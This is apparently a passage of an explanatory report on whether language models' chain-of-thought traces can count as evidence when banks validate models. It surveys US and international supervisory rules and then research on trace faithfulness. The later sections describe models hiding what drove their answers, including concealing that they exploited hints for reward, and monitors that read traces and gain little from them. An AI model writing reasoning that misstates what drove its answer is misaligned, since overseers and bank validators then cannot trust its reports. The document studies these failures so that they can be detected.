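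An opaque model did not necessarily fail under SR 11-7. If a bank could not run an important test, for lack of data or some other reason, the agencies wanted it to record the gap, tell senior management, and compensate with controls such as limits on the model's use. The bank was supposed to reject a model only if its deficiencies were too severe for such controls to address. The bakery's lender could therefore have used its model without a chain-of-thought trace, provided it admitted that it did not know why the model made its recommendations and used it only to sort files for loan officers.

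### Explainability becomes a concern of its own

The OCC addressed AI more directly in its 2021 handbook for examiners, which reprinted much of SR 11-7 with additions. Among the things a bank's policies might contain, the OCC listed standards for documenting the "conceptual understanding of models, including AI approaches". Law360's *3 Ways to Limit Risks of Black Box AI in Financial Services* cites another of the handbook's suggestions, that a bank's method for assessing risk should consider the explainability of AI models. The article suggests more testing before use and more monitoring afterwards for models that are complex or keep changing their own parameters.

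In May 2022, Kevin Greenfield, the OCC's deputy comptroller for operational risk policy, presented the agency's views on AI to a House of Representatives task force in *Statement of Kevin Greenfield*. According to Mondaq's *Supervisory Expectations for Artificial Intelligence Outlined by US OCC*, explainability came first among the four key risks in his statement. The concern was that customers might suffer from outcomes nobody at the bank understood, and that a bank might be unable to apply model risk management to a process it could not explain.

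Mondaq's summary defines explainability as the extent to which a bank's personnel understand and can explain the outcomes of its AI processes. By this definition, explainability depends on what the staff know, not on whether the system prints its reasoning. If an examiner asks why the bank referred the bakery and a staff member reads out the model's five lines of explanation, she has not shown that she understands the outcome. Her answer would be much stronger if she could add that the bank had varied the ratio on 200 similar files and that the recommendation had changed where the policy implied it should.

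The handbook didn't last. The OCC rescinded it on 17 April 2026, together with its own version of SR 11-7.

### The revised guidance of April 2026

On that day the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued new joint guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The text itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, has the same title as the 2011 attachment but is much shorter. Effective challenge and the three components of validation survive. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, describes the change as a shift to a more flexible approach that relies on principles. Several of the differences affect what a trace could be good for:

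| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method with quantitative output, even if its inputs are qualitative | A complex quantitative method; simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules fall outside |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |
| Documentation | Detailed enough for people unfamiliar with the model to understand it | "Adequate", with continuity and the tracking of problems as examples of its benefits |
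| Sensitivity analysis | Recommended where it suits the model | No mention |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Size of bank | All banks, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| A bank that departs from the guidance | Banks "should ensure" that their policies are consistent with it | No supervisory criticism for non-compliance |

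The new guidance drops the old sentence about readers unfamiliar with a model, which set the expectation that a chain-of-thought trace came closest to meeting. It still treats good documentation as useful, but a bank can no longer cite an official description of what an outsider should be able to learn from it.

Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI models from the guidance on the ground that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic systems can take actions, such as sending a payment, as well as produce text. Even without this exclusion, the bakery's model might fall outside the new definition, which calls for "quantitative estimates", because it produces one of three words. A prompt that asked for a probability of default would produce a number, but the model would still be excluded.

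The federal guidance excludes the language model itself but still covers an ordinary scorecard that takes its inputs from one. Suppose the language model only reads the bakery's accounts and passes the revenue, cash and loan payments to the scorecard, which produces the score. The agencies include a critical assessment of data quality and inputs among the tests a developer may run, and here those inputs include the figures the language model extracted. If its trace gives a page number for each figure, a validator can compare a sample with the accounts and calculate an error rate. This is probably the easiest way for a trace to contribute to a validation that the guidance still covers.

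The Federal Reserve accepts interpretability measures or benchmarking in place of theory for some models, and supporters of traces could also cite this provision. But it applies to models within the guidance, which include AI that is neither generative nor agentic, such as a classifier that combines hundreds of small decision trees. A bank can extend it to a language model only by analogy. The agencies don't define an interpretability measure, but a trace would be an unusual one. SHAP, a common method of feature attribution, gives each input a number that a validator can recalculate and compare across files. If a trace contains the sentence "the shortfall is small and the record is good", a validator still has to change the shortfall and see what happens in order to measure its effect.

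Benchmarking, the other option in that sentence, is easier to apply. The bakery's lender could run its old scorecard and the language model on the same thousand files and investigate every large disagreement. The 2011 guidance sensibly cautioned that a close match counts in a model's favour but can give a bank false comfort. For example, two systems that learned from the same loan officers could easily make the same mistakes.

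Many banks will buy their language model from a vendor, and a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. The agencies acknowledged this problem in 2011 and again in 2026. Their 2011 advice was more concrete, telling banks to require evidence from the vendor about the product's design, test results and a statement of its limitations, and to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking where they could not inspect the model. In the current text, the Federal Reserve treats it as sound practice to understand the vendor model's design, development data and performance, and to document and justify any changes made for the bank's own needs. For a language model, the most important of those changes is often the prompt. A bank that followed this advice by analogy would learn almost nothing about the development data from chain-of-thought traces, and it could document its prompts without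 them.

Banks must still manage generative AI even though the guidance excludes it. Footnote 3 says a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for anything the guidance does not cover. SR 11-7 had a similar footnote, which called for qualitative approaches that were not models to go through "a rigorous control process". So the bakery's lender must still decide how to control its model, but it no longer has an official list of tests to follow.

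Supervisors may give more detailed advice later. In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. Such a request seeks evidence and opinions from the public and does not impose duties, but banks could use their replies to ask how much weight an examiner would give to a chain-of-thought trace.

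### What still binds a bank

The 2026 text contains no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise that non-compliance with it will not lead to supervisory criticism. An examiner should therefore not criticize a bank merely because its validators skipped a step it describes. Under footnote 1, however, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies can still act on violations of law or on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". "Unsafe or unsound" is banking law's general term for imprudent conduct that puts a bank at risk.

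Suppose a bank approves 2,000 loans on a language model's advice without testing whether the model detects equipment leases, and defaults rise. Under SR 11-7, an examiner could have pointed to the missing validation as a departure from the guidance. Now the examiner would have to argue that the lending was unsafe or unsound, or that it broke a particular law.

A bank that keeps traces as evidence should expect other people to read them, and the traces might not help the bank's defence. They would show that the model gave a reason for each recommendation. But if 150 of them leave out lease payments that are plainly in the accounts, they would also show that the bank had signs of the error in its own records and that nobody had checked.

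Some duties come from regulations, which agencies can't repeal by withdrawing a handbook. In its handbook, the OCC mostly wrote about what banks "should" or "may" do, but it wrote that independent and competent staff "must" perform audits, and cited a federal regulation on internal audit systems. Fair-lending law also imposes duties, and it matters more for chain-of-thought traces because the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must be accurate.

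American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the agencies have left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves, especially about agentic AI. It also cites a Gallagher Re and MIT report that found US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That count is not specific to banks, but a bank that documents its tests only to satisfy examiners may also need those documents in court.

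### What the OCC tells its examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54), a framework for examiners. "Super Intelligence", or SI, is the current US administration's term for AI. The OCC uses it for the technologies that federal law previously called artificial intelligence and for their promise and potential, so it includes a tool that drafts emails and does not imply a machine cleverer than people. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, which the April guidance leaves out. The uses the OCC lists include credit decisions.

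*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the OCC expects banks to operate in a safe and sound manner and obey the law, whether the technology is old or new, but does not expect them to assess their own use of AI against the framework. Morrison Foerster nevertheless advises that the framework gives banks insight into what examiners may consider. Banks that read it will probably prepare answers, even if nobody has told them to.

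The framework has sixteen components, including permitted use, human oversight, vendors, testing and documentation, but none is titled explainability. According to Morrison Foerster, explainability is one of about nine factors a bank may weigh when it classifies the risk of a use, along with the consequences of the decision, how easily the bank can reverse it, the sensitivity of the data and the system's autonomy. The classification affects how strong the controls should be. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

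Under this approach, poor explainability is a reason for more oversight, more testing or less autonomy, not for disqualifying a system. The bakery's model could be hard to explain and still fall into a moderate class if it can only refer files to a loan officer, who then reads the accounts. It would belong in a higher class if it could decline applicants by itself.

A bank could misuse traces at this stage by rating the model's explainability as high because every recommendation comes with five clear lines of explanation. That rating would lower the model's risk class and justify lighter testing, including less of the testing that would show whether the explanations are accurate. It would be safer to rate the model as hard to explain until validators have tested its stated reasons on the kind of file it will handle.

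The framework draws on older model risk management practice but does not require banks to follow it. Morrison Foerster reports that some of the older principles "may be instructive" for developing, validating and monitoring these systems. A bank may adapt the frequency, scope and independence of validation for reasons that include the possible consequences, the pace of change, reliance on vendors and the fact that the same input may not always produce the same output. If the bakery's file produces "refer" in 17 runs out of 20 and "approve" in the other three, one trace explains at most one run, so the validator needs all 20 traces to describe what the model does.

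Traces may be most useful for performance monitoring. Banks may look at average performance and at rare events that could cause serious harm, and may observe a system as it runs. An automated reader of traces, which Korbak and colleagues recommend using alongside other methods, would be one form of this monitoring.

The compliance component concerns a bank's legal obligations, which SI does not change. Morrison Foerster notes, however, that SI's complexity and opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or to detect that the bank has broken a rule. A trace removes this opacity only to the extent that it faithfully reflects how the model reached its output.

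### Is there still a requirement to satisfy?

Neither the April guidance nor the November framework sets a validation requirement for language models that read loan files, so there is none that a trace could pass or fail. SR 11-7 was also guidance, not strictly a requirement, although the agencies wrote that all banks should confirm that their practices conformed to it. The April guidance is even less of a requirement, because it excludes generative AI and the agencies promise not to criticise banks that ignore it. Banks must still follow the law, including fair-lending law and the bar on unsafe or unsound practices, which applies to their conduct whatever the model writes.

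In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to write formal policies for model risk, have the board or its delegates approve them, and review them every year. The agencies later rescinded this guidance, but that did not cancel the banks' policies. If a bank's policy requires an assessment of conceptual soundness for every model, and the bank classifies its language model as a model, its validators must make that assessment until the bank changes the policy, and internal audit can hold them to it.

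So the bank itself has to decide what a trace can count for, and it would do well to write the decision down before a validator needs it. The bakery's lender might adopt rules like these:

- Validators may cite a trace to show where the model found a figure, once they have checked the figure against the file.
- They may use traces to choose which files and inputs to test, and must record the test results separately.
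- A loan officer who overrules the model notes which line of the trace, if any, was wrong.
- Nobody may cite a trace as the reason for a recommendation unless tests on similar files have shown that changing the stated reason changes the result.
- The validation report lists the influences that the bank has tested for and the ones it has not.

An internal auditor could check the bank's records against each of these rules. A policy that only required the system to be "explainable" would be much harder to audit, because the developers could meet it by pointing to the chain-of-thought trace.

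## What supervisors in other countries ask for

US supervisors left language models out of their model risk guidance. Several other countries have rules broad enough to include them, so a bank that operates internationally may still have to validate its loan assistant to a supervisor's standard. Most of these rules call for some form of explainability but give little detail about how to demonstrate it.

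### The Financial Stability Institute on chain of thought

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) directly addresses whether a chain of thought explains a language model. It is Occasional Paper 24 of the Financial Stability Institute, which supports bank supervisors around the world and is part of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution in Basel owned by central banks. The paper is not binding, and it gives the views of its four authors, not those of the Bank or the Basel committees that set standards.

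They distinguish explainable models from interpretable ones, though banks often use the two words interchangeably. A model is explainable to the extent that a person can learn why it produced an output, such as a recommendation to accept a credit application. It is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand its inner workings. A bank may be able to explain a model that it can't interpret by describing how the model behaves. By these definitions, the bakery's trace looks at first like an explanation, since line 5 gives a reason for the referral.

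The paper warns against reading a trace this way. By its account, chain of thought began with people writing out their own reasoning in a prompt for the model to imitate. A bank could do this by pasting in a loan officer's worked analysis of a garage before asking about the bakery. Although anyone can read that analysis, nobody can see how the model uses it. Newer reasoning models write the steps themselves, and the paper cautions that an "appealing explanation" may not represent the model's internal reasoning. It cites no experiment for this, so a supervisor who wants evidence has to look to the research on faithfulness.

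The paper also lists problems with existing explanation methods, drawing on research into SHAP and similar techniques, such as LIME. An explanation may misrepresent the model, change sharply after a small change in the input, or fail to hold for a wider population. There is no accepted measure of whether it is correct or complete, and a misleading one can sound plausible. A trace can have all of these faults, but a bank would still face them if it used SHAP instead. The paper therefore suggests that supervisors may need to require several methods together.

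They also distinguish global explanations, which cover a model's overall behaviour and matter most to validators and regulators, from local explanations, which cover a single output and matter most to the customer. A chain-of-thought trace accompanies a single output, so it is at best a local explanation.

For customers, the paper favours counterfactuals, such as telling an applicant that the bank would have approved her mortgage if her average debt had been 15% lower. The bakery might be told, "We would have approved this loan if you had $100,000 of cash available for payments." The bank can check this by rerunning the file with that change, as in a sensitivity analysis. A few hundred such checks on different firms would also begin to give the validator a global explanation.

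Insurance supervisors have gone further in naming methods. According to a summary by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a July 2025 paper by the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers could allow complex AI only on the condition that it is used with tools such as LIME or Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP. Where the risks are high or the tools have limitations, an insurer could choose a simpler model. The summary's examples do not include a model's own written reasoning.

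### Trading explanation for performance

Strict explainability rules could keep banks from using models that predict better than their current ones. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want supervisors to recognise this trade-off openly. As a first step, developers would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by comparing the two on substantially different kinds of input. A more consequential step would be a waiver letting a bank use a model that falls short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better".

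Suppose the bakery's lender tests its scorecard and language model on 1,000 old loans, 80 of which defaulted, and has each system pick out the 200 riskiest. If the scorecard catches 48 of the defaults and the language model catches 52, the difference could easily be luck, and the lender has no case for a waiver. If the language model catches 70, and does about as well with restaurants and dental practices as with bakeries, the lender has a much better case.

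The waiver is also only for models whose explainability gap is limited, which may rule out language models, and the authors take into account how risky the use is. They write that banks may never know how the underlying models were trained, and that this may confine language models to low-risk work. On that view, a loan assistant would probably need a narrow job, such as sorting files for officers, before a waiver was worth discussing. The trade-off between explainability and performance may also be smaller than it looks. The authors acknowledge an alternative view, from Canada's banking supervisor and the Global Risk Institute, that complex models do not always predict better than interpretable ones.

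A bank with a waiver would have to compensate for what it can't explain. The paper suggests frequent tests of whether outputs stay stable and repeatable, some of them run by outsiders, along with monitoring, stronger data governance and human oversight. It also suggests circuit breakers, which automatically stop a model in extreme or unexpected conditions, and being ready to withdraw the model quickly if serious flaws appear. Of these safeguards, only human oversight is likely to involve reading traces.

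The paper proposes tighter limits for models that set a bank's regulatory capital, the money it must hold against losses. Supervisors could allow complex AI only for certain risk categories and exposures, or set a higher floor on its results. Under Basel III, the current international capital standard, a bank's own models can't bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard formulas give. If the formulas give $10 billion and the bank's models give $6 billion, the bank must use $7.25 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, it must then hold $580 million instead of $480 million. A hypothetical floor of 85% would raise this to $680 million.

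A floor like this limits the damage from a wrong model without anyone having to understand the model. Loan recommendations have no exact equivalent, but capping the size of loan the assistant may handle has a similar effect.

### Britain and Canada

In Britain, the main text is *SS1/23* (2023), issued by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness. The statement sets out five principles for managing model risk and applies to firms that have permission to calculate regulatory capital with their own models. These are mostly larger banks, so a small lender with the bakery's loan assistant could fall outside it.

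The statement can apply to language models used by banks within its scope. Its definition of a model allows qualitative output, so a one-word recommendation to refer an application can qualify. In a letter that RegAlert reproduces, UK regulators describe the statement's principles as "technology-agnostic" and say the regulators deliberately included factors relevant to AI. The PRA published the statement in May 2023, before reasoning models existed, and it gives no guidance on reasoning traces.

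Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the PRA understands explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The trace is non-technical, but a reader of its five lines can't tell whether she has learned anything about the model's workings, as the definition requires. The PRA also treats a lack of explainability as one factor in a model's complexity, and greater complexity raises the model's risk rating. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it somewhat ironic that model risk rules make explainability matter most for the models that lack it.

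In their letter, the regulators promised to build on the principles in 2026. The PRA had already discussed AI with 21 firms in October 2025, according to its notice *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). In April 2026, it used *LIAF01/26* (2026) to tell firms with approved internal models to assess their stress-test models against SS1/23 as well. This widens the use of SS1/23 but doesn't settle what would count as an explanation of a language model. Financial Institutions News reports that a public-private AI Consortium has explainability in generative AI on its agenda.

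The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms in Britain treat customers, has published examples of good and poor practice in firms' use of AI, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026). The examples are meant to help firms apply the existing rules to AI.

Canada has the clearest guidance on this question. The federal supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), issued *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect on 1 May 2027. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers and the Canadian branches of foreign banks, in proportion to their size and risk.

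OSFI defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, "including AI/ML methods", that processes input data to generate results. Those results need not be numbers. For AI, OSFI uses an OECD definition that counts recommendations and decisions as outputs. The term "generative AI" does not appear in the guideline, but a language model that reads loan files and recommends a referral fits both definitions.

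Banks asked OSFI for more help with explainability during the consultation, and OSFI's *Guideline E-23* letter records that it added guidance for each stage of a model's life. Owners consider how much transparency and explainability a model needs before they build or buy it. Developers follow explainability requirements, which may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, the law and the possible effect on customers. Independent reviewers may evaluate how explainable the model's workings are for the intended use, and confirm that its outputs are "appropriately explainable". At deployment, the bank reviews these requirements again and gives "explanatory outputs" to the people who need them.

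OSFI's guidance therefore covers both the model and its individual outputs, and makes explainability something a reviewer can assess. It does not list acceptable methods or mention reasoning traces. A trace could reasonably be one of the explanatory outputs a loan officer receives, but the bank has to decide whether it is adequate, and the reviewer can challenge that decision.

### The European Union

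The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area. Its guide to internal models covers the models that banks use to calculate regulatory capital, and a July 2025 revision added a section on machine learning. The guide does not cover a loan assistant that only recommends approval or referral. If the bank used the assistant's assessments to estimate the default probabilities behind its capital figures, the guide would apply and its requirements would be strict.

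Those demands come from the Basel standards. When the Basel Committee first let banks use their own models, it warned that a "black box" which staff did not understand well gave no confidence in the ratings. The capital rules also require results to be "plausible and intuitive", but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite the Dutch central bank and markets authority as saying that an unintuitive result from AI sometimes turns out to be the better estimate. A trace could make this problem worse, because a language model can write an intuitive reason for almost any result.

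The EU's AI Act, which is a law rather than supervisory guidance, classifies AI systems by use. Any system that evaluates the creditworthiness of natural persons (people, not companies) is high-risk, including a language model, unless it is used to detect fraud. If a bank assesses a baker who trades in her own name, it is assessing a person, and the Act's credit duties can apply. If her bakery is a limited company, they generally would not.

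For high-risk systems, the Act covers both levels of explanation. The provider must supply technical documentation and design the system so that its users can interpret the output. A person significantly harmed by a decision can ask the deployer, here the bank, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not mention reasoning traces. An applicant who received only the five lines would learn some elements of the decision, if the lines were accurate, but little about the system's role, such as whether the loan officer had changed anything.

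The Act entered into force in 2024, and its credit duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models includes a form listing the information that developers should share. If a bank in the EU buys a language model, its validators may be able to use the completed form to learn things about the model's design that would not appear in its traces, however many they read.

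### Singapore and Hong Kong

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. They cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*). Institutions can phase them in, with the first sections applying from October 2027 and the rest by October 2028 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). The later sections include the controls over an AI system's life cycle, which cover most of the work on testing and explanation.

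MAS expects institutions to decide how best to meet the guidelines based on the nature and scale of their AI use. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists transparency and explainability among the life-cycle controls in the November 2025 draft. *Singapore*, a note on the draft by another law firm, Bird & Bird, lists credit decisions among the uses that would face stricter explainability and testing requirements. A bank in Singapore should therefore expect to do more for a loan assistant than for a tool that drafts emails.

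Singapore also has more practical material than most places. In March 2026 MAS released a toolkit with case studies from financial institutions, and the banks' association published a handbook on guardrails for generative AI. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes both. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that in 2024 MAS observed a general lack of established ways to explain generative AI's outputs, and noted that banks may have no ready set of correct answers for testing some newer uses.

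The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) has treated generative AI mainly as a customer protection issue. In an August 2024 circular, it told banks to be open with customers about their use of the technology and, while it is at an early stage, to keep a person involved in decisions. Its 2019 general principles on AI call for an appropriate level of explainability. Both documents predate the spread of reasoning models, and neither covers how much weight a bank can give a chain-of-thought trace as evidence.

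### How the rules compare

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Generative AI | What the bank must be able to explain | What evidence counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: SS1/23 | In effect for banks with approved internal models | Not singled out; the definition is broad enough | Mainly the model | Independent validation, with no method named for language models |
| Canada: E-23 | Takes effect on 1 May 2027 | Not named; the definition is broad enough | The model's workings and its outputs | A reviewer's assessment against the intended use |
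| Euro area: ECB guide | In effect for capital models | Only if it helps to calculate capital | Mainly the model | The validation standards for capital models |
| EU: AI Act | In force; credit duties first set for August 2026, delay proposed in November 2025 | Yes, if it assesses a person's credit | The system to its users, the decision to the applicant | Technical documentation for the system |
| Singapore: MAS guidelines | Issued; apply in stages from October 2027 | Named | Explainability was among the draft's controls | Largely for the institution to decide, in proportion to risk |
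| Hong Kong: HKMA circulars | In effect | Named in the 2024 circular | An appropriate level, with openness to customers | No specific method |

The requirements differ most in who has to comply. The PRA selects banks by the models they use to calculate capital, MAS covers all financial institutions, and the EU regulates a particular use of AI. A small lender with an advanced loan assistant could fall outside the British statement but within the Singaporean one, even though its model poses the same risks in both countries.

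The rules also differ on vendor models. MAS's guidelines hold institutions accountable for AI that third parties develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). OSFI's rules also cover vendor models. Japan's supervisor accepts that a bank may have to validate a vendor's model using the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has the strictest rule that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found, under which a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. Read literally, that rule would exclude every commercial language model, whether or not the vendor supplied chain-of-thought traces, because even the developers don't fully understand these models.

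Switzerland's supervisor, FINMA, provides one of the better examples of what good evidence might be. Where a bank had to justify decisions to clients, auditors or others, FINMA examined explainability in greater depth. It sought to understand what drives an application's results or how the application behaves under different conditions, to judge whether the results were plausible and robust. Sensitivity analysis would supply much of this evidence.

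### One loan assistant in two countries

Suppose a US bank uses the bakery's loan assistant both at home and in its Toronto branch, with the same model, prompt and three permitted recommendations.

In the United States, the federal guidance excludes generative AI, so the bank decides under its own policy whether to validate the assistant fully or to call it a productivity tool and test it lightly.

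From May 2027, the Toronto branch will have much less choice about the process. It will have to identify the assistant as a model and rate its risk, considering factors such as autonomy and customer impact. Unless the risk is negligible, the branch must list the assistant in its inventory with the version, approved uses, known limitations and names of the reviewer and approver. Someone independent of the developers then reviews the assistant.

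The developers also need an explainability requirement that suits the use. They could require that, in at least 90% of referrals, correcting the problem stated in the trace changes the recommendation to "approve". To test this, the reviewer takes 200 referred files, corrects the problem stated in each trace, and runs the files again. If the recommendation changes to "approve" in 150 cases, the rate is 75% and the assistant fails. A good reviewer would reject a requirement that every recommendation merely come with a written reason, because even a false trace would satisfy it.

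The branch could still use the assistant. OSFI lets a bank approve a model with known weaknesses if the bank has compensating controls or can justify the use. The branch might limit the assistant to sorting files, tell loan officers that about a quarter of its stated reasons failed the test, and have them work from the accounts. The traces would have helped the reviewer choose what to change in each file, but the evidence in her report would be the test counts, 150 and 50.

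The US office could run the same test and would get about the same 75%. But no supervisory guidance directs it to set the requirement, appoint an independent reviewer or record the failure. The assistant would have passed if the office had accepted "comes with a written reason" as its standard.

The two offices would also respond differently when the vendor releases a new version. OSFI lists version updates among the changes a bank should track and expects a review when the model is modified, so the branch would have to consider whether its 75% still holds. The US office would do this only if the bank's own policy required it. The US guidance doesn't prevent a bank from doing more, so the simplest course is probably to validate the assistant once, to the Canadian standard, and use the results in both countries.

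## How often traces leave out what drove the answer

A trace that omits the real reason for a recommendation can look just like one that includes it. To tell them apart, researchers set up cases where they already know part of the reason, mainly using two kinds of test. In a hint test, they add a cue to the prompt, pick out the cases where it changed the model's answer, and count how many of those traces mention it. In an intervention test, they delete or corrupt part of a trace and see whether the answer changes. In the bakery example, a hint test could show whether the trace mentions the address when the address affects the answer, and an intervention test could show whether the ratio in line 3 affected the answer.

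Researchers have reported that models mention hints that influenced their answers anywhere from less than 2% to 99% of the time. Some of this spread comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from which hints the researchers chose and what they counted as a mention.

### Planting a hint

Hint tests usually use multiple-choice questions, where a changed answer is easy to spot. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, as follows:

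1. The model answers a question without a hint.
2. It gets the same question again, with a hint that points to a wrong answer chosen at random.
3. If it switches to that wrong answer, Young counts the case as influenced. All other cases drop out.
4. Another language model reads the trace from each influenced case and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

This gives a disclosure rate, which Young calls a faithfulness rate:

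$$\text{disclosure rate} = \frac{\text{influenced cases whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced cases}}$$

If 50 of 200 answers switch to the hinted one, and the traces for 30 of those 50 acknowledge the hint, the disclosure rate is 60%. The other 150 answers don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that cues such as an expert's supposed opinion swayed models' answers, though the traces never mentioned the cues. Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models in 2025. According to Young, they found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints for reward, fewer than 2% of traces mentioned the exploitation.

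Young found that traces acknowledged hints more often. The models answered 300 questions from MMLU, a broad academic exam, and 198 graduate-level science questions. Hints given in words changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained almost none of the difference. QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, which both have 32 billion parameters, scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

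The kind of hint mattered about as much as the model. Traces acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models seem more likely to mention a cue that looks improper than one that looks ordinary, such as a postcode on a loan application.

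A bank would also want to know how common unreported influence is across all runs, not just those where a hint changed the answer. Young tested 12 models on 498 questions, each with five kinds of written hint, for a total of 29,880 runs. In 3,115 of them, about 10%, the hint changed the answer and the trace did not acknowledge it.

Some of these may not be real omissions. Almost any added text can change the answer of a model that is unsure between two options, and Young ran each question only once without a hint. Suppose 300 answers switch to the hinted one and 90 of the traces don't mention the hint. If the hint's content didn't cause 30 of those 90 switches, those 30 traces left nothing out, and the disclosure rate should be 210 out of 270, or 78%, instead of 70%. Running the questions again with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint would show how often such switches happen.

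### A cue inside a document

A model reviewing a loan file is more likely to be swayed by something in the owner's letter or a retrieved document than by a note giving the right answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, 100 scenarios that called for a judgement, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The cue was a user preference, such as liberal or conservative.

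The researchers placed the same cue either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which is how an agent receives a file it has opened. The cue was either a summary that stated the preference outright or raw emails, notes or browsing history from which the model had to infer it. A bank's loan assistant that retrieves the bakery's documents gets most of its information in the least direct way, as raw material from a tool.

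Gema and colleagues also set a stricter standard than Young. A trace passes only if it states a decision to fit the answer to the preference, so mentioning the preference in passing isn't enough. Their main measure covers all cases with a cue where the model took a position and had not already done so without the cue:

$$\text{unreported influence} = \text{share of answers that follow the cue} \times (1 - \text{share of those whose trace says so})$$

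If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of their traces report its influence, that influence goes unreported in 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, of all cases.

All 15 models reported the influence less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when they had to infer it than when a summary stated it. The rate of unreported influence was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools. When Gema and colleagues showed 11 of the models only the documents and asked which preference the documents revealed, each model was right more than 80% of the time, so the models had not simply missed the cues.

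A bank may not be able to fix this by telling the model to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. That instruction narrowed the gap in omission rates between user messages and tool results for seven models and widened it for four. On the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mostly because omissions became more common for user messages, so the change was not an improvement. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning did not reliably help either.

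Gema and colleagues then asked another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to detect when an answer had followed the user's preference. They scored it by how often it rated an influenced case above an uninfluenced one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored between 0.71 and 0.73 when given the documents, the trace and the answer. Removing the trace lowered the score by at most 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. Nearly all of its success came from comparing the documents with the answer, which a validator can do without a trace.

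### Removing and corrupting steps

Intervention tests measure whether the text of a trace affects the answer. The main versions come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), who worked mostly with one 175-billion-parameter model at Anthropic. In one test, they cut the trace off after each sentence and asked the model to answer immediately. In others, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there, reworded the trace, or replaced it with rows of dots.

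To summarise the truncation test, they plotted how often the model gave its original answer against how much of the trace it had seen. If the model had made up its mind before writing anything, the curve is flat at 100%. The area above the curve measures how much the answer depended on the trace:

$$\text{AOC} = \sum_n w_n \left(1 - \int_0^1 m_n(x)\,dx\right)$$

Here $m_n(x)$ is the share of $n$-sentence traces that lead to the original answer when the model receives only the first fraction $x$ of the trace, and $w_n$ is the share of all traces that have $n$ sentences.

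The results depended heavily on the task. On easy school science questions, the area was 0.02, and the model was right 96% of the time with or without a trace. On algebra word problems, the area was 0.44, and the full trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Rows of dots did not improve accuracy and rewording did not reduce it, so the trace's effect apparently did not come just from extra computing time or from information hidden in its phrasing. Lanham and colleagues also found that, on most tasks they studied, larger, more capable models depended less on their traces.

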